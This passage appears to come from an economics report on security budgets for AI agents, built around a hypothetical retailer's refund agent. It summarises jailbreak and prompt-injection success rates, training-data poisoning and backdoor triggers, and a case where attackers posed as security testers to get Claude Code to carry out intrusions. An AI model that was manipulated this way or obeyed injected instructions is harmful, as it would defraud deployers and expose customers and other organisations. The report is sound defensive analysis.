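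The evidence therefore supports a v of roughly 1.5% to 9% a year for an attack with real consequences. A typical loss would be under $1,000, but the mean could be between a few thousand dollars and about $120,000. The retailer's $150,000 is a reasonable figure for a serious incident, and the Grok theft shows that a single prompt injection can cause a loss that large. A 20% chance of such a loss is much harder to justify. It is still possible for an agent that anyone can message and that can pay out money without a limit, because few of the firms behind these figures are likely to have run one.

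## How much protection the defences buy

The retailer's budget rests on three invented figures. Records of past losses can correct v and L, but not a, the effect of each dollar of defence, which the retailer has put at 0.0005. To check that figure, a buyer needs to know how far a defence lowers the success of attacks, how much money, computing or time it takes, and how often it gets in the way of honest customers. Few defences come with numbers for all three.

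### Filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, small AI models that read a conversation and stop it when it turns to a forbidden subject. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules, the "constitution". The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

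A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors. They paid outsiders to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five questions.

| Filter | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
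|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages: a cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a first filter that reads the model's own calculations | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest filter adds little computation because its first stage, called a probe, reuses calculations that the model makes anyway. The probe passes only about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which uses more computation.

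The fall in cost is well established, but the gain in protection is less certain. If the newest filter were no better than the 2025 design, the testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filter, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the earlier two-stage filter, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

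If the retailer's agent uses $6,000 worth of computing a year, the 2025 design would add about $1,420. If the design also wrongly stopped 0.38% of the retailer's 12,000 refund requests, staff would have to handle 46 of them at $6 each, adding about $270. A filter that added 3.5% as much computing cost as the design and wrongly stopped 0.05% of requests would cut the total from about $1,700 to under $90.

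Even a successful jailbreak may help the attacker less than it seems. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

The retailer can learn little from this about refund fraud, because these filters screen for dangerous subjects, and a dishonest customer asks for a refund in the same words as an honest one.

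Figures on prompt injection are closer to the retailer's problem but less reliable. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of attacks typed by the user but 97.13% of those hidden in material it was reading (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 35 hidden attacks succeeded, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

Another approach is to redesign the agents so that injected text cannot redirect them. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* covers a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another, developed by James Peters-Gill and colleagues. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards. If staff had to handle an extra 3.2% of the retailer's refund requests as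 a result, the retailer would pay about $2,300 a year. That would be worthwhile if the expected loss were $30,000, but not if it were the $1,786 that Coalition's insurance claims suggest.

### What independent testers find

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But they now take more work to find. For biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as long on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from roughly ten minutes to roughly seven hours.

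The hours experts need to break a system's defences may soon be a poor measure of protection, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers protect against some harms far better than others. Davies reports that it took five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to attack, and Davies credits the improvements to investment in engineering. A retailer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is safe.

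*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the same differences in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. The estimate was $24 for the weakest area of Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

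These prices are for an unskilled attacker. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Each price covers finding a jailbreak once, and later attackers may pay nothing to reuse it. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts on that model.

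Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. About three quarters of the contestants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts are independent, somebody who tries 20 times has a 6% chance of breaking the most resistant model and a 91% chance of breaking the least resistant.

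A low attack success rate is of little use if the model also refuses honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to similar harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score best. The index gives more weight to refusals, since it covers only harms that almost everybody condemns. It does not yet cover malicious use of an agent's tools, which is the retailer's main worry.

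### What adversarial testing costs

A public contest is beyond a small firm's means. Gray Swan's relaunched contest for AI agents offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), ten times the retailer's expected loss on its original assumptions. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million for some 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents each before its own costs. At that price, crowds are a cheap source of attacks only for a buyer that needs millions of them.

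The retailer could instead hire a tester for 40 hours, which would cost $4,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If the agent is as weak as the models that Davies describes, the tester will get in within a couple of hours. If it is as strong as Anthropic's newest filter, in which testers found one serious weakness in 1,736 hours, a 40-hour test has only about a 2% chance of finding one. The $4,000 is therefore much better spent on an untested system than on a well-tested one.

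Automated attacks cost even less. FAR.AI's prices apply to honest testers as well as attackers, so a few hundred dollars of automated testing would have shown that two of its four models were vulnerable. If testing at that price finds nothing, it rules out only the easiest attacks.

Testing reduces the risk only if somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds. The retailer can tighten its own refund rules, but it has to wait for the vendor or the developer to fix the rest. Thorough testing and repair can remove every weakness only under the strict conditions that Majumdar and Chavan set out.

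### Poisoning and backdoors

The 250-document result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

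The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

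The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which does little harm and is much less useful to an attacker than stealing money. Souly and colleagues did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

They did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, which is more serious, but the attacker must plant examples in a much smaller and better-guarded dataset. A retailer that fine-tuned a model on its customer chats would let customers write part of that dataset.

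#### Filtering the data

Developers usually defend against poisoning by filtering out poisoned documents before training, but removing only some of them may not stop the attack. Suppose an attack fails with 100 poisoned documents and works with 250, and the attacker plants 1,000. A filter that removes half leaves 500, and one that removes three quarters leaves 250, so the attack still works. A filter that removes 90% leaves 100 and stops it. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter has to remove 99% to get down to 100.

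Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter with a 99% detection rate would still let through enough poison for an attack to work if attackers planted 29 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is 0.000029% of the training data in their calculation. They also assume that the filter never discards good text. Real filters do, and stricter filtering makes the model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne report that many filters detect poison well in small trials but discard too much good data at the scale of a full training run. One team of researchers has produced poisoned data that evaded defenders who knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

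Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant known malicious samples to see whether their filters catch them. This is a cheap way to measure a detection rate, and a deployer could reasonably ask its developer for the figure.

#### Scanning the finished model

Prompting a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and even when a similar phrase replaced it. Guessing the trigger is impractical. If it were a random string of ten lower-case letters, trying every possibility at a million strings a day would take nearly 400,000 years.

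Scanning a model's weights does not require guessing which inputs trigger a backdoor. However, Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judges such audits expensive and liable to miss small distortions. Methods for removing a backdoor after training are also immature and costly.

Even a good scanner might not be worth much to the retailer. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a harmful backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. About 98% of its alarms would be false. If a backdoor would cost the retailer $150,000, its expected loss is $150 a year, and responding perfectly to every true alarm would save it $135 of that. A large bank that would lose $100 million to a backdoor could justify paying up to $90,000 for the same scan, less the cost of the false alarms.

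#### Signatures and records of origin

Checking a model file's digital signature costs very little, but it cannot detect poisoning that happened before the publisher signed the file. A company that hosts a model can run a similar check by regularly comparing the running copy's fingerprint with that of the approved copy. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this does not work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed copy to compare them with.

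Records of origin, such as the web address and date of each training document, help a developer trace a backdoor to its source after somebody discovers it, but they do not block an attack either. Saving the state of the model at every step of training would give a fuller record but would overwhelm most storage systems. Many of these controls also slow researchers down.

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that all four ways of protecting integrity (securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use) are "significantly underdeveloped", and that market incentives alone probably won't fix this. In one real case, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past its safeguards.

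Banerjee and Aarne suggest that buyers use models from more than one developer, which may be the most practical option for a deployer. The retailer could have a second company's model review large refunds, since a backdoor in one model is unlikely to be in the other. This would cost a few cents of computing per refund.

### Fitting the measurements to the models

Adversarial testing comes closest to the smooth curve that Gordon and Loeb assume. Testers find the easiest weaknesses in the first hours, and each later discovery takes longer. If the retailer's $4,000 test and the repairs that follow halve its risk, a is 0.00025, half the value the retailer assumed. A second test would reduce the risk by less.

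A better filter design can cut both cost and risk, so filters do not follow a single curve. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the filter that reads question and answer together cost 50% more than the 2025 design and had 53% fewer weaknesses per attempt. On the curve v/(az + 1), raising spending by half can never cut the remaining risk by more than a third. The newest filter did at least as well for less than a fortieth of the cost. These improvements give buyers a reason to avoid long contracts.

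In two cases, spending on defences gives almost no protection until it passes a threshold. One is filtering training data, where catching half the poison may be no better than catching none. The other is preventing a single large loss when 500 people a year try to fool the retailer's agent. Even if each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's contest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. It would take another tenfold reduction, to 0.03%, to bring that down to 14%.

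A few cheap measures provide most of the protection. The clearest example is limiting what the agent can do. In Alhindi's test, restricting its tools cut successful attacks from 48% to 7%. If that took $2,000 of staff time, *a* would be about 0.003. Choosing a resistant model may cost nothing, and FAR.AI's estimates differ between models by a factor of more than 100.

The table shows how these differences change the retailer's budget under the curve v/(az + 1). The last column replaces the original 20% chance of a $150,000 loss with the more realistic 9% chance of a $116,000 loss.

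| a | Effect of the first $2,000 on the risk | Best budget | Chance of a successful attack | Spending plus expected loss | Best budget with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | cuts it by 6% | $0 | 20% | $30,000 | $0 |
| 0.0001 | cuts it by 17% | $7,321 | 11.5% | $24,641 | $218 |
| 0.0005 | cuts it by 50% | $5,746 | 5.2% | $13,492 | $2,569 |
| 0.005 | cuts it by 91% | $2,249 | 1.6% | $4,699 | $1,245 |

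The best budget is small when a defence is very weak, because it isn't worth buying, and when it is very strong, because a little of it is enough. For any value of a, the best budget is at most $7,500, which is the 25% limit for this curve.

At a = 0.0001, the retailer should spend $7,321, or 27% more than before, and its chance of a successful attack is still more than twice as high. Misjudging the slope hardly matters to the budget. If the retailer spent $5,746 because it believed a was 0.0005, and a was really 0.0001, the mistake would cost it only $157 a year. But the lower slope leaves the retailer with more risk and raises its total cost by 83%.

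Limiting the agent's authority is therefore more worthwhile when defences are weak. The $5,000 daily cap on refunds saves the retailer $5,692 a year when a is 0.0005 and $14,841 a year when a is 0.0001. At the lower value, the retailer no longer needs to buy any other defence.

For a firm with a smaller expected loss, whether to spend at all can depend on the slope. With the 9% risk, cutting a from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduces the best budget from $2,569 to $218.

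### What the developer provides free

The retailer pays nothing extra for much of its protection, because the price of the model usually includes the developer's training against jailbreaks, filters, adversarial testing and any measures against data poisoning. These defences also improve without any effort by the retailer, as the 40-fold rise in the time AISI's experts needed to find jailbreaks suggests.

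Free protection normally reduces what the retailer should spend itself. If the developer's work cuts the chance of a $150,000 loss from 20% to 5%, the retailer's best budget falls from $5,746 to $1,873. If the chance falls below about 1.3%, the retailer should spend nothing itself.

Replacing an extremely weak model can increase the amount worth spending on other defences. On Gordon and Loeb's other curve, the retailer's best budget was zero at a 99% chance of a loss and about $37,200 at 90%. A deployer using a model as easy to break as DeepSeek-V4-Pro might therefore find that other defences become worth buying only after it changes models.

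A deployer that runs an open model itself gets the model's trained-in refusals but not the filters that the developer runs on its own servers. Artificial Analysis tests open models without such filters for that reason. If the retailer moved to an open model, it could scan the weights for backdoors, but it would lose filters with measured benefits in exchange for a scan whose benefits are uncertain.

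The retailer should also check which harms the free protection covers. Developers have put most effort into preventing help with weapons, which is why Davies found such a large gap between biological misuse and other harms. Those safeguards mainly protect third parties and do almost nothing to stop a customer who lies about a broken kettle to get a refund. An excellent filter for chemical weapons is therefore no reason for the retailer to spend less on refund checks.

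## Why deployers may spend too little: losses that fall on others

A check on refunds protects the retailer, but a control that stops its agent leaking addresses mostly protects its customers. Economists call a loss or benefit an externality if it falls on someone other than the firm whose decision causes it. Every budget calculated for the retailer so far is a private optimum, which minimises the retailer's spending plus its own expected loss. The social optimum minimises spending plus everyone's expected loss. If attacks also hurt outsiders, the social optimum is usually higher, and the retailer has no financial reason to spend the difference.

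### Adding other people's losses to the budget

Gordon and Loeb ignored outsiders in 2002. They added them, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). If E is the damage that a successful attack does to other people, the condition for the best budget becomes

−S′(z, v) × (L + E) = 1

Counting losses to others doesn't change how much each dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but it makes the reduction worth more. The 37% ceiling then applies to everybody's losses together, so for the two original classes of breach function the socially best budget is at most 37% of v(L + E). The ceiling therefore rises by 37 cents for each dollar of expected loss to others.

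The 2015 paper slightly overstates this as a limit on how much the budget itself should rise. A deployer with the retailer's breach function and an expected loss of $2,000 should spend nothing if it counts only its own losses. If others also expect to lose $1,000, the socially optimal budget is $449, or 45% of the others' expected loss.

Suppose an attack that costs the retailer $150,000 also costs other people, mostly customers whose details the attacker sells, $350,000. As before, the chance of an attack is 20% without extra defences, and the first $2,000 spent on them halves it.

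| | Best for the retailer | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a year | $5,746 | $12,142 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Retailer's remaining expected loss | $7,746 | $4,243 |
| Other people's remaining expected loss | $18,074 | $9,899 |
| Total cost to everyone | $31,566 | $26,284 |

Moving to the higher budget would leave the retailer about $2,900 a year worse off and other people about $8,200 better off. The retailer would find it hard to recover its loss by raising prices, because customers can't see whether it guards its agent better than a careless competitor does.

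The daily cap on refunds can widen the gap. If it limits the retailer's own loss to $40,000 but does not protect customers' data, the retailer has much less reason to pay for other defences and cuts them to $2,000. The chance of a successful attack rises to 10%, and other people's expected loss almost doubles, to $35,000. However, the cap combined with $10,490 of other defences would bring the total cost to everyone down to $24,780, the lowest so far.

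### When one deployer's safety depends on another's

The losses can also fall on other deployers, whose own decisions then change. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but at the time almost none screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and reached the plane in a transferred bag.

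Deployers that share a data source or a tool library for their agents are in a similar position. Suppose the retailer and another shop both add tools to a shared library, and an attacker who gets into either shop's system can plant a malicious tool in the library. Each shop faces a 20% risk of a direct attack, which it can remove by spending $18,500 on protection. If the other shop is unprotected, it also faces a 15% risk of an attack passed on by that shop. Its own protection does not stop that attack, because its agent trusts the library. A successful attack costs a shop $100,000. The table shows one shop's expected cost, including protection.

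| | The other shop protects itself | The other shop does not |
|---|---|---|
| This shop protects itself | $18,500 | $33,500 |
| This shop does not | $20,000 | $32,000 |

If neither shop protects itself, each has a 20% chance of a direct loss and, if it avoids that, a 15% chance of an indirect one, so its overall chance of a loss is 32%. Each shop's best choice is to copy the other, so there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither shop can gain by changing its decision alone. Either both shops protect themselves, or neither does and each is $13,500 worse off.

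The other shop's carelessness matters because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second attack does no further damage. Protection is then wasted whenever the loss would have come through the other shop anyway, which lowers its value from $20,000 to $17,000, less than it costs. The assumption is reasonable for a stolen customer list, since a thief can publish it only once, but less so for undeserved refunds, which add up. If losses add up, protection is worth $20,000 whatever the other shop does, and both shops buy it.

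If protection costs between $17,000 and $20,000, each shop will pay for it if confident that the other will too. A subsidy of just over $1,500 to one shop would be enough, because the other would then protect itself without a subsidy. At $25,000, each shop would rather stay unprotected whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each shop about the other wouldn't solve it. A regulator would need to fine unprotected shops more than $8,000 to be sure that both protected themselves.

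The incentive to protect can be much weaker in larger groups. Suppose ten deployers share the library and each unprotected one has a 15% chance of infecting each of the others. If the other nine are unprotected, a deployer has only a 23% chance of escaping infection from all of them, so protecting itself is worth $4,632. This value falls towards zero as the group grows. Kunreuther and Heal contrast such contagion with a bomb, which can explode on only one plane. If each unprotected deployer endangered only one other, chosen at random, protection would still be worth about $17,200 in a group of ten. A poisoned tool that every agent loads is more like contagion.

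One proposal is for an industry association to set a rule and let its members refuse to deal with anyone who breaks it. A tool library could do something similar more easily, since its operator can reject contributions from firms that don't meet a standard.

### Weakest links and best shots

How badly a group underspends depends on how its members' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possible combinations with city walls. Safety can depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link), or, when there are several walls, on the highest one (the best shot).

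A shared model that learns from its deployers is closest to a weakest-link system, in which everyone's safety depends on the firm that does least. If a vendor fine-tunes one customer-service model on the chats of all its client shops, a fraudster only has to poison the chats of the shop that checks them least. Varian finds that identical firms in this position need not underspend, however many there are, because a firm that does less than the others lowers its own safety as well as theirs. But any lower level of effort that all the firms share is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by raising its effort alone. The firms can therefore get stuck spending too little.

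Firms do underspend when protection costs some of them more than others. Suppose three shops share the model and each has the retailer's $150,000 loss and 20% risk. Two can buy a dollar's worth of protection for a dollar, but the third has no technical staff and must pay $4. The third shop stops at $1,873 worth, and the others gain nothing by buying more than that. The three shops together would do best if each had $3,477 worth, which would cut the chance of a successful attack from 10.3% to 7.3%. The other two shops should therefore help pay for the third's protection. Weakest-link systems also become less reliable as they grow, since a larger group is more likely to include a firm that finds protection expensive.

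(If only the developer can protect the model, as is usually true of training data for the largest models, the deployers' efforts don't combine at all. The developer's effort is the only one that counts.)

Shared test results are a best-shot case. Once one shop finds a phrase that makes a vendor's agent pay undeserved refunds and the vendor fixes the flaw, other shops gain little from repeating the test, so each would rather wait for someone else to pay for it. If a $4,000 test is worth $1,500 to each of ten shops, none will buy it alone, even though it is worth $15,000 to them together. If one of the ten is larger and would gain $5,000, it will buy the test and the other nine will benefit for free.

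Varian adds that the firm with the most to gain may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. Here the cheapest tester is probably the vendor, which knows the product and would need to run each test only once. The vendor has a reason to test if it must pay for its clients' losses, but may not if it only sells the software.

### When protection is excessive

So far, protection by one deployer has never harmed another. It can do so if it sends attackers elsewhere.

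Suppose a fraudster is going to rob one of two similar shops of $10,000 and will pick the one that looks easier. If the shops look the same, each has an expected loss of $5,000. A visible $4,000 safeguard makes either shop look harder to rob than an unprotected rival. If only one shop buys it, that shop pays $4,000 and its rival loses $10,000. If both buy it, they look the same again, so each pays $4,000 and still expects to lose $5,000. Buying is cheaper for each shop whatever its rival does, so both buy, and their combined cost is $18,000 instead of $10,000.

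A safeguard's effect on others depends heavily on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so each device discourages theft generally and protects owners who never paid for one. A retailer's refund logs and its check against the order database work similarly, because a fraudster discovers them only by attempting fraud. A public notice that the shop verifies all refunds may move the fraudster to another shop.

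Lelarge proves that the share of firms that protect themselves is always too small in its model, although the paper is sometimes read as support for the claim that firms may overspend. The model's attackers strike at random, so one firm's protection never diverts attacks to others. If protection is complete, each firm that buys it makes the network safer and gives the rest less reason to buy. If protection is only partial, the first buyers can increase the others' incentive, and adoption may stay close to zero until enough firms have joined. Defences for AI agents are partial, so a standard that brings in the first group of buyers could do more good than the size of that group suggests.

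The structure of a network can lead firms to overspend on security even when attacks are random. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) gives an example with one firm at the centre and four around it. An attack starts at one of the five at random and spreads through any firm that isn't immune. Each firm chooses its probability of being immune, and a higher probability costs more.

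| | Central firm's immunity | Immunity of each outer firm | Expected infections | Cost of protection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose for themselves | 20% | 100% | 0.16 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Social optimum | 100% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.04 |

The central firm spends too little on protection because the outer firms' protection already shields it, and the outer firms buy complete protection because the central firm is poorly protected. The social optimum has four times as many infections as this outcome but costs 28% less overall. For AI, the central firm would be a vendor and the outer firms its client shops. The example suggests that forcing every shop to spend more could be the wrong remedy if the vendor is the one that underspends.

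These results depend on the firms' positions. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, when attacks are random, firms in identical positions spend too little if they all choose the same level of protection. They prove the same for firms in tree-shaped networks, which have no loops, if the cost of extra protection rises steeply enough.

The 2016 version considers attackers who see every firm's defences and choose the target from which an infection will spread furthest. A firm's spending then makes infection less likely to pass through that firm, but makes the others more attractive as starting points. If the second effect is larger, firms can all spend too much, and each firm's spending increases the pressure on the rest to spend more.

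Whether the retailer spends too little or too much probably depends on the attack. Hidden instructions that a fraudster scatters across the web reach every shop at once, so protecting one shop doesn't divert the attack to others. Professional refund fraudsters try shops in turn, so they are easier to divert. A leak of customers' data harms people who have no defences of their own to adjust, so the main concern there is underspending.

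If customers leave after a breach and buy from a rival, the rival gains much of what the retailer loses, so that part is not a loss to society. Suppose such transfers make up $50,000 of the $150,000. The socially optimal spending then falls from $12,142 to $11,416, which is still almost twice what the retailer would choose.

### Which losses fall outside the deployer

The most obvious external loss for a shop is the harm to customers when their data is stolen. The usual estimates of breach costs, including IBM's $4.99 million, measure what the breached organisation pays. They include some of the harm to customers indirectly, through compensation and lost business, but not the hours victims spend closing fraudulent accounts or stolen money that nobody refunds. The OECD's entry on data taken from Microsoft and Salesforce agents gives no cost.

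The best evidence of harm to third parties through a jailbroken system is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded against a handful of them.

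The attackers told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it took. In one example in the report, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

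Anthropic was both developer and deployer, because Claude Code is its own product. It bore the cost of a ten-day investigation, the new safeguards and the bad publicity. The breached organisations bore the rest, which was almost a pure externality, since nothing in the report suggests that their own use of AI had exposed them. But the jailbreak did not cause the whole loss. The group was state-backed and relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it might have broken into some of the same targets without Claude, or with another company's model. Stronger safeguards on one model protect strangers less if attackers can switch to one with weaker safeguards, which is the diversion problem again.

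There have been other cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, scams and influence campaigns. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. These figures cover misuse of one company's models, and they count attackers and targets rather than losses.

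The retailer's agent could not run such a campaign because it has no tools for scanning networks. It might still write a convincing phishing message for a stranger or, if it can send email, deliver it to other customers under the shop's name.

Evidence is thinnest for losses that arise when others reuse a deployer's poisoned outputs. Suppose an attacker gets the retailer's agent to put hidden instructions into its product descriptions. A price-comparison agent might obey them, and a developer might later collect the page as training data. The retailer would lose almost nothing in either case. The nearest documented example is Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek's R1, but that poisoning came from a person, not a deployer's corrupted agent.

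### How large the external share is

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of losses from attacks on AI systems that falls on parties other than the deployer. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. This supports the view that deployers may spend too little, but it gives no ratio for AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* uses ratios of $0.30 to $1.50 in losses to others per dollar of the firm's own loss, but these are assumptions. The retailer's $350,000 works out to $2.33 per dollar, which is above that range and therefore a pessimistic assumption.

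The retailer's figures show that the ratio matters a great deal. The last column gives the total extra yearly cost to everyone because the retailer spends $5,746 instead of the socially optimal amount.

| Loss to others per $1 of the retailer's loss | Loss to others per attack | Best budget for everyone | Yearly cost of underspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $45,000 | $6,832 | $152 |
| $1.00 | $150,000 | $8,954 | $1,329 |
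| $1.50 | $225,000 | $10,247 | $2,616 |
| $2.33 | $350,000 | $12,142 | $5,282 |
| $10.00 | $1,500,000 | $23,690 | $41,571 |

If others lose $0.30 for every dollar the deployer loses, the ratio assumed for retail, underspending does about $152 of harm a year. Almost any inspection would cost more than that, so the harm is too small to justify much intervention. The underspending becomes serious when others lose ten dollars for every dollar the deployer loses. As the ratio rises, the socially optimal level of spending rises fairly slowly, but the harm from ignoring it rises much faster.

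Losses that fall on others can also determine whether a deployer should spend anything. With the 1.54% risk and $116,000 loss taken from Coalition's claims, the best amount for the retailer itself to spend was zero. If each attack also cost other people $350,000, the best amount for society as a whole would be $1,788.

A deployer can judge roughly which row applies to it by what its agent can access. If the agent can access only the current customer's order, a successful attack exposes one person's details at a time, and the first row is probably closer to the truth. If it can search the whole customer database, one injected instruction could expose thousands of people's details, and the lower rows become plausible for a shop of any size.

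## What liability rules would change

A deployer that must pay for the losses its agent causes other people has a reason to prevent them. The economist Steven Shavell worked out this case for liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A firm that pays for all the harm it does counts that harm as a business cost, so it applies the marginal rule to everybody's losses instead of only its own, and a regulator doesn't have to calculate the best budget.

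Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if its care fell below a legal standard.

Suppose a successful attack costs the retailer $150,000 and other people $350,000. Under strict liability, the retailer faces the full $500,000 and spends $12,142 a year on safeguards, provided that it could pay the damages. Under negligence, if courts set the standard at the same $12,142, a retailer that meets it also bears its own remaining expected loss of $4,243, for a total of $16,385. A retailer that spends less must also compensate the other people harmed, which raises its expected cost to at least $26,284, so it complies.

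| Rule | Spending a year | Total cost to the retailer | Expected loss that others bear | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to others | $5,746 | $13,492 | $18,074 | $31,566 |
| Strict liability | $12,142 | $26,284 | $0 | $26,284 |
| Negligence, standard at $12,142 | $12,142 | $16,385 | $9,899 | $26,284 |

Strict liability and negligence produce the same care, but negligence leaves customers with the losses that reasonable care does not prevent. Shavell points out that this affects whether firms take on a risky activity. A shop with the same risks but fewer refunds might have an agent that saves it $20,000 a year. Under negligence the agent costs the shop $16,385, so the shop keeps it, although the agent costs everyone a combined $26,284. Under strict liability the shop would drop it.

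Negligence maintains spending on assurance better than strict liability does when many victims never claim. If customers recover only half their losses on average, a strictly liable retailer cuts its spending to $9,402, and if they recover 17.5%, it spends $7,192. Under negligence, the retailer would still spend the full $12,142 as long as it expected to pay more than 17.5% of its customers' losses, because meeting the standard removes all of its liability.

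### When courts cannot see the care

That advantage depends on a court being able to tell whether the retailer met the standard. A judge can see a contract for a filter or an invoice for a test, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone read the agent's logs in March or repeated the test after the vendor changed the model. Suppose $7,000 of the ideal $12,142 pays for safeguards that courts can check, and they require only those. The retailer will stop at $7,000, which is more than it would spend to protect only itself. The chance of a successful attack is then 4.4%, and other people's expected loss is $15,556, 57% higher than if the retailer had spent the full amount. Under strict liability, a court does not need to examine how careful the retailer was.

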